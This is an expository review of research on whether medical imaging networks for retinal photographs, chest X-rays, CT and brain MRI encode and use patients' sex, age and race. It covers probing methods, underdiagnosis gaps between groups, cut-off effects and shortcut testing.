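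Dieck and colleagues then ruled out several explanations for how the network tells men from women. In women with two X chromosomes, each cell switches one of them off at random, which might leave a patchy pattern in the retina. The team tested photographs from 36 people with Turner syndrome, who have only one X chromosome and so cannot have that pattern. The network still classified 33 of them as female. The team also drew boxes around the optic disc and fovea in 15,000 photographs, but the size and position of the boxes barely separated men from women.

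Vessel angles were more promising. The team chose the angle between the upper and lower veins on the nasal side of the disc, because people can judge it easily, and built an online quiz around it. Participants read a tutorial, practised on 50 photographs with feedback and took a test on 50 more. The 210 participants averaged 54 percent, and combining their answers gave 58 percent. (The reply lists 30 ophthalmologists and 190 others, which adds up to 220.) Ophthalmologists did no better than the others.

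The top players' scores of around 70 percent are little evidence of skill. If 210 people guessed at random on 50 photographs, the best of them would probably score about 70 percent too.

Delavari and colleagues describe a further study that used BagNet, a network design that scores small patches of the image separately and adds up the evidence. This lets researchers see which patches counted towards "male" or "female". The optic disc supplied most of the evidence for men, and the macula supplied most of the evidence for women. BagNet cannot measure the distance from the disc to the fovea, so it must rely on local detail, which the BagNet researchers did not identify.

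Converting the other studies' results to *d*², as with the cues for race, puts them on one scale. The table shows each *d*² as a share of the *d*² needed for an AUROC of 0.97, the best published result for predicting sex from retinal images.

| Source | Method | Result | Share of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dieck and colleagues | People judging mainly a vessel angle | 54% of photographs | under 1% |
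| Delavari and colleagues | Ophthalmologists after training | 66% of pairs | about 5% |
| Yamashita and colleagues | Formula using hand-defined measurements | AUROC 0.78 | about 17% |
| Dieck and colleagues | Neural network | 83% of photographs | about 51% |

The shares are approximate because the patients differed. The 66 percent in Vancouver is less impressive than it sounds, because choosing between two photographs is easier than classifying one. People with the same skill would classify about 61 percent of single photographs correctly.

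Hand measurement has improved since then. Yamashita's group reported an accuracy of 80.4 percent for its 2026 formula. At that accuracy, the formula would account for about 41 percent of the signal. But the group called its AUROCs in the schoolchildren an "accuracy rate", and if 80.4 is also an AUROC, the share is about 21 percent. Either way, the formula still leaves out most of what the best network detects.

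### Unnoticed or out of reach

Anyone can see some features once someone points them out. Delavari and colleagues compare their result with a study of people who sort day-old chicks by sex, a job thought to take years to learn. After researchers described one distinguishing feature to novices, they soon performed as well as professionals.

The retina seems to hold no single feature of that kind. The number of vessel nodes showed the largest verified difference in Vancouver, but alone it would classify only about 56 percent of people correctly. Reaching an AUROC of 0.97 would take about 80 independent features of that strength. A person can see a vessel branch but can't count some 340 nodes at a glance and weigh the total against 79 other measurements. For sex in the retina, the evidence supports a few unnoticed features and a larger number that people can measure but can't combine by eye.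 The unexplained remainder may also include details too faint for people to see.

Hand X-rays of adults offer similar evidence. Yune and colleagues cite a formula that identified sex with 91 percent accuracy from eight measurements of the hand and wrist bones in people over 18. A person with a ruler can therefore record the information, even though radiologists looking at whole images did no better than chance. The formula does not cover children, who made up much of Yune's sample, so the network may have used other features to identify their sex.

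Doctors see the signs of age in a chest X-ray, but they judge them less precisely and less consistently than a network does.

For race, part of the signal is probably beyond human perception, since networks also found it in heavily filtered X-rays and in counts of grey shades. But ordinary X-rays also contain visible clues. Radiologists can judge age, sex, disease and body build at least roughly from an X-ray, and those four together gave an AUROC of 0.65. A radiologist who judged them perfectly and knew how to weigh them would get about 65 percent of pairs right, almost the same score the ophthalmologists reached for sex after 15 minutes of training.

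## Probing models that were trained for something else

Nearly all the networks described so far learned to predict sex, age or race because researchers gave them those labels. When a hospital buys software to detect pneumonia, nobody has trained its network to predict race, so researchers probe the network's embeddings to find out whether they contain information about race.

### How a probe works

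The researcher freezes the disease network's weights and removes its prediction layer. The remaining layers turn each X-ray into an embedding, a list of numbers *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ. The researcher then trains a small classifier, called the probe, to predict the attribute from the embeddings of one group of patients, and measures its AUROC on other patients.

The usual choice is a linear probe, which gives the probability of the attribute as

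*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w*₁*z*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*z*ₙ + *b*))).

Training the probe adjusts only the weights *w* and the constant *b*, using the same cross-entropy loss as before, usually with a penalty on large weights. For DenseNet-121, the probe has 1,025 parameters, while the frozen network has almost seven million. The network's own prediction layer has the same form as a linear probe, so the probe tests whether the attribute is present in a way that layer could use.

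The probe must be tested on patients who have no images in its training data. MIMIC-CXR holds almost four images per patient, and a brain MRI study described below found that embeddings can be used to match scans of the same person. A probe trained on one of a patient's X-rays might therefore identify the patient from another.

### What else can produce a high score

A powerful probe may work out the attribute by itself. In the extreme case, a "probe" as large as DenseNet-121 could predict race from the raw pixels, and its success would tell us nothing about any other model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for language models. They gave each word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it, which is possible only by memorising. They then calculated

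selectivity = accuracy on the real attribute − accuracy on the random labels.

Linear probes tended to be more selective than probes with hidden layers. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, low selectivity makes it impossible to tell whether a probe found the property or something spurious. This check doesn't carry over well to medical images. Words recur in new sentences, but a random label given to one patient doesn't help predict another patient's label, so every probe would score at chance on new patients.

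A probe can also predict race from signs of disease, such as fluid around the lungs, if the network encodes them and they are more common in one racial group. In CheXpert, 41 percent of White patients' scans and 33 percent of Black patients' scans are labeled as showing this fluid, so predicting race from that label alone gives an AUROC of ½ + (0.41 − 0.33)/2 = 0.54. Gichoya's team got no more than 0.57 on CheXpert using all the disease labels together. Disease therefore explains a small part of a probe score near 0.8, although the labels leave out severity.

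The most important check is to run the same probe on a network that cannot have learned the attribute. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that a probe can read a good deal of information even from random features. For example, Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, probed three copies of one network on brain scans of 546 people from six research sites. One copy was trained on about 41,000 brain scans, another was trained on CT scans, and the third had random weights. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes identified the site with scores of 0.948, 0.926 and 0.956, respectively. A probe given the raw scans, shrunk to 12 by 12 by 12 points, scored 0.95.

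Without those comparisons, the first score would seem to show what the network had learned. Rahbar also shows that small samples can produce a spurious effect. On one random division of the participants, training on brain scans appeared to help a probe predict autism, with a score of 0.241 against 0.084 for random weights, but the difference averaged 0.023 over 50 divisions.

A low score shows only that a linear probe could not predict the attribute from the layer tested. *Excess Separability* (2026) calls this weak evidence of absence. In Rahbar's networks, for example, age was fairly easy to predict from the middle layers (*R*² of 0.36 to 0.43) but almost impossible to predict from the last (0.02 to 0.13).

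### Why a successful probe does not show use

Glocker and colleagues probed DenseNet-121 networks trained to detect 14 conditions in chest X-rays. Probes predicted race about as well from a network trained only on everyday photographs. The team also trained a disease network on White patients alone, so it could not have learned how racial groups differ. A probe still predicted race from its embeddings with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.79, practically the same as for the network trained on all patients. Probes predicted sex with AUROCs above 0.90 from networks trained on all patients, on men only, and on everyday photographs.

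To explain what a probe can show about use, Glocker and colleagues return to the points that differ in colour and shape. If colour depends only on a point's horizontal position and shape only on its vertical position, a network trained on colour can discard the vertical position, and a probe for shape will fail. If all the blue points are circles and all the orange ones are crosses, a network trained on colour will separate the shapes as well. But a probe for shape also succeeds in the first section's example, where shape gives no information about colour. A successful probe is therefore necessary for showing use but not sufficient. Glocker and colleagues compare the probe to a diagnostic test that catches every case but has an unknown rate of false alarms.

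They tried three other methods to narrow the possibilities.

**Resampling the test set.** The CheXpert network wrongly cleared 23 percent of ill Black patients at a cut-off that wrongly cleared 20 percent of ill patients overall. The figure for Black patients on MIMIC-CXR was 25 percent. The Black patients were also younger and had different rates of disease, so encoded race was not the only possible explanation. The team drew new test sets from the same patients, allowing repeats, so that the racial groups were equal in size and similar in age and disease. The figures fell to 20 and 21 percent. A gap remained for fluid around the lungs, where the network detected 72 percent of cases in Black patients and 78 percent in White patients on the resampled CheXpert images.

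Resampling changes which patients are in the test set but not how the network behaves, so a hospital with the original mix of patients would still see the original gap.

The team trained a multitask network to predict disease, sex and race. Its AUROCs for disease were almost identical to those of the disease-only network, so adding race and sex to the training brought no benefit for disease prediction. That could also happen if the disease-only network had already learned to encode race. But race was much easier to predict from the multitask network than from the disease-only network, with an AUROC about 0.17 higher. For sex, the difference was about 0.07. Training on disease alone had evidently done little to make the network separate the groups.

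Principal component analysis finds the direction in which a set of embeddings varies most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to it, and so on. Glocker and colleagues plotted the embeddings of 3,000 patients along the first four directions. In the disease-only network, the first direction separated ill patients from healthy ones, and neither sex nor race formed a visible pattern. In the multitask network, the first direction mainly separated patients by sex, the second by disease, and the third and fourth by race.

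Glocker and colleagues take this as a sign that the three are largely unrelated in that network. This is modest evidence because the method forces its directions to be at right angles, and weak relationships may not be visible in a plot. Their statistical tests did find some relationships. The disease-only network's scores for fluid around the lungs were distributed differently in Black patients than in the other two groups, even after resampling, while scores for men and women did not differ significantly. The team found no strong evidence that the network uses race, but did not rule it out.

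In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) applied the same inspection to a foundation model trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. Along the three main directions of variation in its embeddings, 10 of 12 comparisons between sexes or racial groups showed a significant difference, compared with 4 of 12 for the disease-only network. These counts don't measure how large the differences are. The three directions covered 37 percent of the variation in the foundation model's embeddings, compared with 53 percent in the disease-only network's, so the foundation model probably keeps more information unrelated to disease.

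### Readable attributes and useful ones

Kim and colleagues, whose results for sex and heart failure appeared in the first section, used 230,697 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and six foundation models, four of which were trained only on everyday images. They studied 24 attributes, including 20 illnesses from hospital records, as well as ten findings that radiologists report, such as an enlarged heart.

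For each attribute *a*, they subtracted *ẑ*(*a*), the linear prediction of the embedding from *a*:

*z̃* = *z* − *ẑ*(*a*).

For a binary attribute such as sex, this roughly removes the difference between the average man's embedding and the average woman's. The table shows how much the AUROC of the retrained disease classifiers then fell.

| Attribute | Probe AUROC | Typical odds ratio | Fall in AUROC |
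|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 1.47 | 0.018 |
| Irregular heartbeat (atrial fibrillation) | 0.775 | 1.41 | 0.015 |
| Age | *R*² = 0.555 | 1.25 | 0.012 |
| Anaemia | 0.672 | 1.33 | 0.009 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.830 | 1.27 | 0.0015 |
| Sex | 0.942 | 1.10 | under 0.001 |

The odds ratio measures how closely the attribute is linked to a finding. It is the odds of the finding in patients with the attribute divided by the odds in patients without it, so 1 means no link. The table converts Kim's log-scale average and ignores the direction of the link. Odds ratios explained about half of the variation in the falls, and adding the strength of encoding explained less than one percentage point more. Removing sex causes almost no fall because sex is only weakly linked to these ten findings.

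Race fits this explanation less well. Race and age have similar typical odds ratios, but removing age lowers performance eight times as much as removing race. Kim and colleagues respond that the link with race is concentrated in a few findings and comes largely through other illnesses, and that information about those illnesses remains in the embedding. The comparison is also rough because they calculated the odds ratio for age by splitting patients at the median, which discards most of the information about age.

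The experiment shows that these classifiers gain very little from linear information about sex, but it doesn't show that their outputs would stay the same if that information changed. The classifier is new each time, so it can make up for a lost attribute by using whatever information is left. A classifier could also give women slightly higher scores than men without becoming more accurate. Removing sex would then change individual predictions but hardly change the AUROC.

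Kim and colleagues partly addressed the limit to linear information by removing five attributes with a non-linear method. The attributes ranked in the same order by effect, with removal of sex and race having about a fifth as much effect as removal of heart failure. However, all the illness data came from one Boston hospital, where 60.5 percent of the images were bedside X-rays. The study also kept the models frozen, whereas developers often retrain them for a particular task.

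### Attributes spread across the whole embedding

In *Persistent Demographic Information in X-ray Foundation Embeddings*, Santos, Marzullo and colleagues (2025) predicted age, sex, ethnicity and insurance type from the embeddings of two foundation models, BiomedCLIP and CXR Foundation. BiomedCLIP was trained on biomedical images and their captions, and CXR Foundation's embeddings have 1,376 numbers. They used probes with hidden layers and kept each patient's images in the same split of the data.

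They then ranked the numbers in the embedding by how strongly they affected the probe, deleted the top 10, 20 or 50 percent, and retrained the probe. Even with half the numbers deleted, the AUROC for sex fell by less than 0.01. Predictions of the other attributes and of disease also hardly changed.

Santos and colleagues conclude that the information is spread redundantly across the embedding. Their result supports this, but it does not show that the information is hard to remove. Sex may correspond to a single direction that involves hundreds of the embedding's numbers, in which case sex could still be predicted after half of the numbers are deleted. Kim's subtraction acts on the direction itself, although non-linear probes could still predict sex afterwards.

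CT scans give similar results. In *Demographic Predictability in 3D CT Foundation Embeddings*, Zheng, Jacobs and Parekh (2024) predicted sex from chest CT embeddings with an AUROC of 0.998, race with an AUROC of 0.878, and age with an error of 3.8 years. Gichoya's network, which was trained to predict race, reached an AUROC of 0.96 on scans from the same lung cancer screening trial, so the general-purpose embedding seems to have lost some of the signal for race but almost none for sex.

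*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared a linear probe on a frozen X-ray model with three radiologists who had more than ten years of experience in chest imaging. The probe was better than the radiologists at identifying patients' sex, age and race from 480 MIMIC-CXR images, selected to include equal numbers from each sex, age and racial group. But the probe had learned from labelled examples, while the radiologists received no practice. Practice might have helped them, since ophthalmologists improved at a similar task after only 15 minutes of it.

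### Sex in brain scans

*Quantifying Privacy Risks in Foundation Model Representations of Brain MRI* (Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, none of which had been trained to predict sex. The scans came from two collections that include healthy people and Alzheimer's patients, OASIS-2 (150 people) and MIRIAD (69 people). The probe was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the fractions of men and women classified correctly, so guessing scores 0.50.

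| Model | What it learned from | OASIS-2 | MIRIAD | Trained on OASIS-2, tested on MIRIAD | Trained on MIRIAD, tested on OASIS-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnatCL | Brain MRI, with anatomy and age | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| 3D-Neuro-SimCLR | Brain MRI | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| DINO-ViT | Everyday photographs | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| SAM-Med3D | Outlining organs in medical scans | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
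| Brain-MRI-SSL | Brain MRI | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

Results vary widely between models, and training on brain scans doesn't explain the variation. A model trained on everyday photographs gave better results than two of the three brain models. *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) likewise found sex easier to read from an everyday-image model than from BiomedCLIP. The five brain-scan models also differ in design and scan preparation, so the comparison can't show which difference matters. MIRIAD has 69 people, so each person accounts for about 1.5 percentage points of a result.

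Scores like AnatCL's may be possible without an embedding model. In Rahbar's study, shrunken raw scans predicted sex with a chance-corrected score of 0.33, or a balanced accuracy of about 0.67. The participants were different, but a score of 0.68 is weak evidence that a model has organised its embedding around sex.

Most probes failed when Bajar and colleagues trained them on one collection and tested them on the other. The embeddings still contained information about sex, since a probe trained within each collection could predict it. A different scanner or way of preparing the scans can shift all the embeddings, which leaves the probe's cut-offs in the wrong place. The 3D-Neuro-SimCLR probe apparently gave every MIRIAD scan the same label, since its balanced accuracy was exactly 0.50 and its precision was very low. AUROC would have been more informative because it is unaffected by a uniform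 shift in the scores. SAM-Med3D's embeddings provide the strongest evidence in the study, because the same probe worked on both collections.

### From recoverable to encoded

Glocker's chest X-ray results give a rough estimate of how much information about race remains in a disease network. The table averages the AUROCs for the three racial groups in CheXpert, converts them to *d*² as in the earlier sections, and shows each as a share of the *d*² for the multitask network, which was trained on race directly.

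| What the network had trained on | AUROC for race | Share of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.71 | 10% |
| Everyday photographs | 0.78 | 20% |
| Disease, White patients only | 0.78 | 21% |
| Disease, all patients | 0.79 | 21% |
| Disease, sex and race | about 0.96 | 100% |

The disease network started from weights trained on everyday photographs, so the second row shows roughly what it encoded before training on X-rays. Training on disease barely changed how much race information a linear probe could read from it. The probe can read race mainly because a general-purpose image network already preserves that information. The embedding still contains race information when race is left out of the training labels, or when the network is trained on a single racial group.

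A fifth of the signal is still enough to classify about 71 percent of patients correctly when two groups are the same size, so the prediction layer could use the information about race. A probe cannot show whether it does, because the researcher removes that layer before the test. The probe's score would be the same whether the layer's weight on that information was large or zero.

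## Whether models use the attribute when they diagnose

To find out whether a model uses an attribute such as race, researchers have studied its diagnoses, especially whether it makes more mistakes on some groups of patients than on others.

### Unequal miss rates

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained DenseNet-121 networks on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, the NIH collection and all three combined. They measured each network's underdiagnosis rate, which is how often it gave the label "no finding" to patients whose records listed a disease. If a hospital used such a network to decide whom a doctor sees first, the patients it mislabelled would go to the back of the queue.

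The team had race and insurance data only for MIMIC-CXR. In that dataset, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients insured by Medicaid. It was often higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups. Women and younger patients also had the highest rates on CheXpert, but men and patients over 80 had the highest rates on the NIH images.

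Glocker and colleagues trained the same kind of network on MIMIC-CXR, and their results show the size of the gap:

| "No finding" on MIMIC-CXR | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Ill patients wrongly cleared | 19% | 17% | 25% |
| Healthy patients correctly cleared | 75% | 74% | 80% |

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that the groups in which their network missed more illness also had fewer false alarms. If the network were simply less accurate on those groups, it should have made more of both errors, so the team concluded that it was selectively underdiagnosing them. Glocker's figures follow the same pattern. This pattern rules out random error as the main cause, but a small shift in one group's scores would also produce it.

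### How one cut-off gives two miss rates

Suppose a model scores patients for a disease, with eight patients in group A and eight in group B, and the hospital treats a score of 0.5 or more as positive. Every score in group B is 0.2 lower than the matching score in group A.

| | Scores of ill patients | Scores of healthy patients | AUROC | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.90, 0.80, 0.65, 0.55 | 0.60, 0.40, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.94 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
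| Group B | 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.35 | 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.94 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

In each group, the ill patient scores higher in 15 of the 16 pairs of ill and healthy patients, so the model ranks patients equally well in both groups. But it misses half of the ill patients in group B and none in group A. Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 for group B alone would give both groups the same results.

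A shift of this kind fits Glocker's figures well. If the scores are normally distributed, the cut-off is 0.88 standard deviations above the average "no finding" score for ill White patients and 0.67 above the average for ill Black patients. The difference is nearly the same for healthy patients. Raising every Black patient's score by about a fifth of a standard deviation would therefore account for almost the whole gap.

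The cause of the shift can't be inferred from its size. A network that recognised Black patients and added a constant to their scores would have the same AUROC within each racial group as before, because the order of patients within the group would not change. A shift with equal AUROCs could therefore come from direct use of race, but it could also occur without any use of race, for example if the Black patients in the collection were younger or had milder disease.

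### Explanations that don't involve race

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, argue that the 2021 study could not tell these possibilities apart. The groups differed in age and in how common disease was. Among women under 40 in CheXpert, for instance, 21 percent of Black patients had the "no finding" label, compared with 15 percent of White patients and 14 percent of Asian patients. They say a single cut-off will give unequal error rates when groups differ in these ways.

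The underdiagnosis rate counts only ill patients, so it doesn't change just because a group has fewer of them. It changes if the ill patients in one group have different or milder diseases. It also changes if the network recognises the group and has learned that its members are usually healthy, in which case it is using the attribute. A difference in prevalence is therefore a rival explanation for a gap between groups, but also the condition under which using race would improve a network's predictions.

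Two of Glocker's experiments help to show whether networks use race when they diagnose. In the Boston training data, 40 percent of Black patients' scans and 29 percent of White patients' had no finding. In the Stanford data, the figures were 10 and 8 percent. Race was more weakly linked to having no finding at Stanford, so using race would have helped a network trained there less. But when the team tested the Stanford network on Boston patients, it wrongly classified 25 percent of ill Black patients and 19 percent of ill White patients as having no finding, the same rates as the Boston network.

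The other experiment was the resampling described in the previous section. Resampling leaves every score unchanged, so if the model added a constant to its scores for race, a gap would remain afterward. But in Boston, the gap between Black and White patients for "no finding" shrank from six percentage points to about one, so most of it evidently came from differences in age and the mix of diseases.

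A gap remained for fluid around the lungs. On the resampled Boston images, the network detected 80 percent of cases in Black patients and 85 percent in White patients, with false alarm rates of 16 and 22 percent, respectively. That again looks like a shift of about a fifth of a standard deviation. The cause could be the network's use of race or differences in severity that the labels don't record.

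Errors in the labels are another problem. In one CheXpert check, the labelling software's agreement with radiologists on "no finding" had an F1 score of only 0.76 (1 is perfect). Systematic errors would be worse than random ones. If doctors overlooked disease more often in Black patients, some ill patients would be recorded as "no finding", and scoring against those records would favor a network that copies the doctors' mistake over one that detects the disease.

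Bernhardt and colleagues point out that Seyyed-Kalantari's interpretation requires biased labels in the training set and accurate ones in the test set, but the team had randomly split both sets from the same collection. The objection is sound, though it doesn't explain the result. If the labels missed disease in Black patients, a fair network would appear to raise too many false alarms for them, and the 2021 study found too few.

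### The 2024 study of encoding and fairness

A stronger test compares many models that encode an attribute to different degrees. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, by Yuzhe Yang and colleagues at MIT and Emory, did this in 2024 with 3,456 networks trained on MIMIC-CXR. The networks covered four labels (no finding, fluid around the lungs, collapsed lung and enlarged heart), four attributes (age, race, sex, and sex and race combined), six training methods, 12 training settings and three random starts.

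For each network, the team trained a linear probe to measure how strongly it encoded the attribute. They also calculated a fairness gap, the difference in miss rates between two groups, such as Black and White patients or people aged 18 to 40 and 80 to 100. With ordinary training, the gap between age groups reached 30 percentage points. Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps:

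| Label | Attribute | Correlation between encoding and gap |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | Age | 0.82 |
| No finding | Sex and race | 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart | Age | 0.81 |
| Fluid around the lungs | Race | 0.71 |
| Collapsed lung | Sex | 0.59 |

The abstract says this work confirms that medical imaging models use "demographic shortcuts" in classifying disease, but the correlations alone can't establish that. Judging from the reported p-values, each correlation rests on only about 25 to 35 networks, which were trained with different settings. Those settings affect everything a network learns. For example, a network that trains for longer may become better at recognising a stiff aorta or an enlarged heart. These signs are more common in old people, so the probe would predict age better. They may also be easier to see in old people, so the network would miss more disease in the young. Encoding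 and the gap would then rise together even if the prediction layer ignored age. Yang's team accepts in the paper that a network can encode an attribute without using it.

The training methods designed to reduce the gap provide better evidence, because the researchers deliberately changed how the network treated the groups. One method showed the network equal numbers from each group. Another, GroupDRO, gave extra weight to whichever group the network was doing worst on. Two others penalised the network if a second network could predict the attribute from its embeddings. On new MIMIC-CXR patients, GroupDRO and one of the penalty methods closed a 20-point gap between age groups in detecting an enlarged heart, while AUROC stayed about the same. The researchers found similar improvements for skin and eye images.

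However, networks with smaller gaps in miss rates for "no finding" tended to have larger gaps in calibration. If a network is calibrated, about 30 in 100 patients who get a score of 30 percent have the condition, and doctors may want that to hold in every group. When a disease is more common in one group than in another, an imperfect model can't generally have both equal error rates and equal calibration. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found a version of this problem in 2021. Women had a higher underdiagnosis rate than men, but women whom the network labeled healthy were less likely to be ill than men whom it labeled healthy.

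### Why the corrections failed at new hospitals

Yang's team next tested the MIMIC-CXR networks on collections from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Networks with a high AUROC in Boston generally had a high one elsewhere, but fairness carried over less consistently. Across the 16 combinations of label and attribute, the correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere ranged from −0.50 to 0.98. It was weak in three combinations and negative in five, meaning that in those five the networks that were fairest in Boston tended to be less fair at other hospitals.

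A gap in error rates between men and women can also appear when a network is used at a new hospital. One network trained at Stanford wrongly cleared men and women at almost the same rate there. In Boston, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

One would expect this if the networks relied on links between an attribute and a disease, because those links vary between hospitals. But patients, scanners and labelling also vary, and any of them can shift one group's scores more than another's. The failure at new hospitals is a serious practical problem whether or not the networks used the attribute.

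The team then asked how a developer with data from only one hospital should choose a network. On average, choosing the network with the weakest encoding of the attribute led to smaller gaps at new hospitals than choosing the one with the smallest gap at the original hospital. The reported p-value, about 10⁻⁹³, overstates the certainty because it comes from comparing 1,000 resamples of the same 42 results, and more resamples would have made it smaller still. Only eight of those 42 results can involve race, all at Stanford, because the other outside collections don't record it. The advice is reasonable for age and sex but has little support for race.

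### Shortcut testing

*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, by Alexander Brown and colleagues at Google and University College London, describes a more direct experiment. The researchers control how strongly a model encodes the attribute, rather than relying on differences that arise during training, and test whether the model's fairness changes too.

Brown's team gave a disease network a second output that predicts age, using the same embedding as the disease output. During training, the errors of both outputs produce corrections to the layers that make the embedding, and the team multiplied the corrections from the age output by a chosen number. A positive number makes the embedding carry more information about age, a negative number makes it carry less, and zero gives an ordinary disease network. The team trained 125 networks per experiment, using 25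 values of this number with five random starts each. They then froze each network and measured age encoding with a linear probe.

The fairness measure describes how steeply a network's detection and false-alarm rates change with the patient's age. A value of 0 means no steady change, and 0.01 means a change of about 10.5 percent per decade of age (strictly, a change in the odds). The outcomes have different interpretations:

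| What happens as encoding increases | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Unfairness grows and accuracy hardly changes | The network uses the attribute as a shortcut |
| Unfairness grows and accuracy improves | The attribute helps diagnosis, and developers have to weigh the benefit against the harm |
| Unfairness doesn't change | The encoding isn't the main cause of the unfairness |
| The encoding itself barely changes | The test gives no answer |

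Brown's team checked the method on NIH X-rays by building training sets with different links between age and fluid around the lungs. In the original data, patients with fluid were about three years older on average than those without. In a biased version they were 11.2 years older, and in a balanced version the ages were about the same. The probe predicts age less accurately when a model encodes it more weakly, so a shortcut shows up as a negative correlation between the probe's error and unfairness. The correlation was −0.224 in the original data and −0.668 in the biased data. In the balanced data it was 0.116, which was not significantly different from zero.

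Among networks that encoded age equally well, with probe errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years, only those trained on biased data had learned to rely on it. Their performance changed by an average of 47 percent per decade of age, compared with 1.6 percent for networks trained on balanced data.

The team also tested race in networks that detect an enlarged heart on CheXpert images. Networks that encoded race more strongly tended to be less fair (a correlation of 0.469), and some networks were fairer than the ordinary one and at least as accurate. By the team's definition, this means the ordinary network was using race as a shortcut.

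In Brown and colleagues' last example, a skin network detected acne less well in older patients. Changing how strongly the network encoded age had no significant effect on fairness. A shortcut had seemed likely because the network encoded age strongly and acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. The researchers suggest other causes, such as acne looking different in older people or less reliable labels for them.

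I would be more cautious about that last result if a decision depended on it. The acne correlation was −0.177 (p = 0.07), and the result for the original X-rays, which the team counts as a shortcut, was −0.224 (p = 0.02).

The two correlations are too similar to support opposite conclusions. The label "shortcut" also oversimplifies the original X-ray result, because reducing the encoding of age made the networks somewhat less accurate.

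Shortcut testing comes closer to testing whether a model uses an attribute than a correlation across ordinary networks does, because the researchers control how strongly each network encodes the attribute. It still compares different networks rather than one network's output before and after the attribute changes. Removing information about age from an embedding can also remove signs of disease that are associated with age. Brown's team also notes that the test detects whether a shortcut is present but doesn't measure how much harm it does.

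### Foundation models and radiologists

In 2023, Glocker and colleagues looked for unequal performance in the foundation model whose embeddings separated patients by sex and race more than a disease network's did. They trained three disease classifiers on its frozen embeddings and tested them on CheXpert patients, resampled to balance race, age and disease. They measured performance as the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. For "no finding", performance on women was 6.8 to 7.8 percent below each classifier's average across groups. For fluid around the lungs, performance on Black patients was 10.7 to 11.6 percent below average.

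A shift in scores alone wouldn't normally cause drops of that size, so these classifiers probably separated ill from healthy patients less well in some groups. But the audit can't show that the encoding of sex and race was responsible. The foundation model had learned mostly from Indian X-rays, and outsiders could use its embeddings but not retrain it. The comparison network had trained on CheXpert itself. All three classifiers did worse than that network overall, so poor fit to the CheXpert images could also explain the gaps.

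In 2025, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared CheXzero with radiologists. CheXzero learned by matching X-rays to their written reports, without disease labels. To diagnose pneumonia, it checks whether an image is closer to the sentence "The patient has pneumonia" or to its negation. On 666 CheXpert images, it performed about as well as three radiologists or better, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.94 for three findings. But its miss rates differed more by sex, age and race than the radiologists' did.

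The comparison by race is very imprecise. About 5 percent of CheXpert images come from Black patients, which would be about 36 of the 666, and only some of those show any given disease. One missed patient could therefore change the miss rate by several points. Small numbers also weaken the study's largest gap, a 100-point difference between young and old patients in detecting breathing tubes in the neck on Spanish X-rays, because only 163 images showed such a tube. The overall pattern by age is more convincing, because the gap exceeds 20 points for 45 of 48 findings.

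The paper suggests that CheXzero might cause these gaps because it encodes demographic information. Kim and colleagues later also tested CheXzero, and removing linear information about race lowered the AUROC of classifiers built on its embeddings by only 0.0013.

### The shared cut-off in 117 models

In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) examined whether groups differ in how well models rank patients or only in errors at the cut-off. They froze nine public image models and trained a classifier on each for each of 13 chest X-ray findings, for a total of 117. Each classifier had a single cut-off, set to detect 80 percent of cases in a separate set of patients.

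The team measured the difference between the racial groups with the best and worst results. Random variation would make this difference greater than zero even if the groups were equal, so the team resampled patients 1,000 times to calculate how large a difference chance would produce.

| Difference between racial groups | Boston | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant difference in AUROC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
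| Models with a significant difference in detection rate | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Models with a significant difference in false alarms | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median difference in false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding | 12 | 6 |

Pooling the test patients across hospitals would have been misleading. In the pooled data, 40 of the 117 models had a significant racial difference in AUROC, because the hospitals had different shares of each racial group.

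The models tended to miss more disease in groups where they raised fewer false alarms, as in the numerical example. Among Boston patients under 40, the typical model raised false alarms for 13 percent of Hispanic patients and 28 percent of White patients. It detected 50 percent of cases in Hispanic patients and 70 percent in White patients.

The lack of significant differences in AUROC doesn't prove that the models ranked patients equally well in every group. In Boston the median difference between the best and worst groups was 0.060. Chance alone would give about 0.046, and for a typical model the difference had to reach 0.082 to be significant, so a real difference of a few hundredths could easily have gone unnoticed. Kim and colleagues reported an average racial gap of 0.069 in AUROC from the same hospital, also measured between the best and worst groups. Much of that gap was probably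 chance too, since the average AUROCs for their four racial groups ranged only from 0.752 to 0.767.

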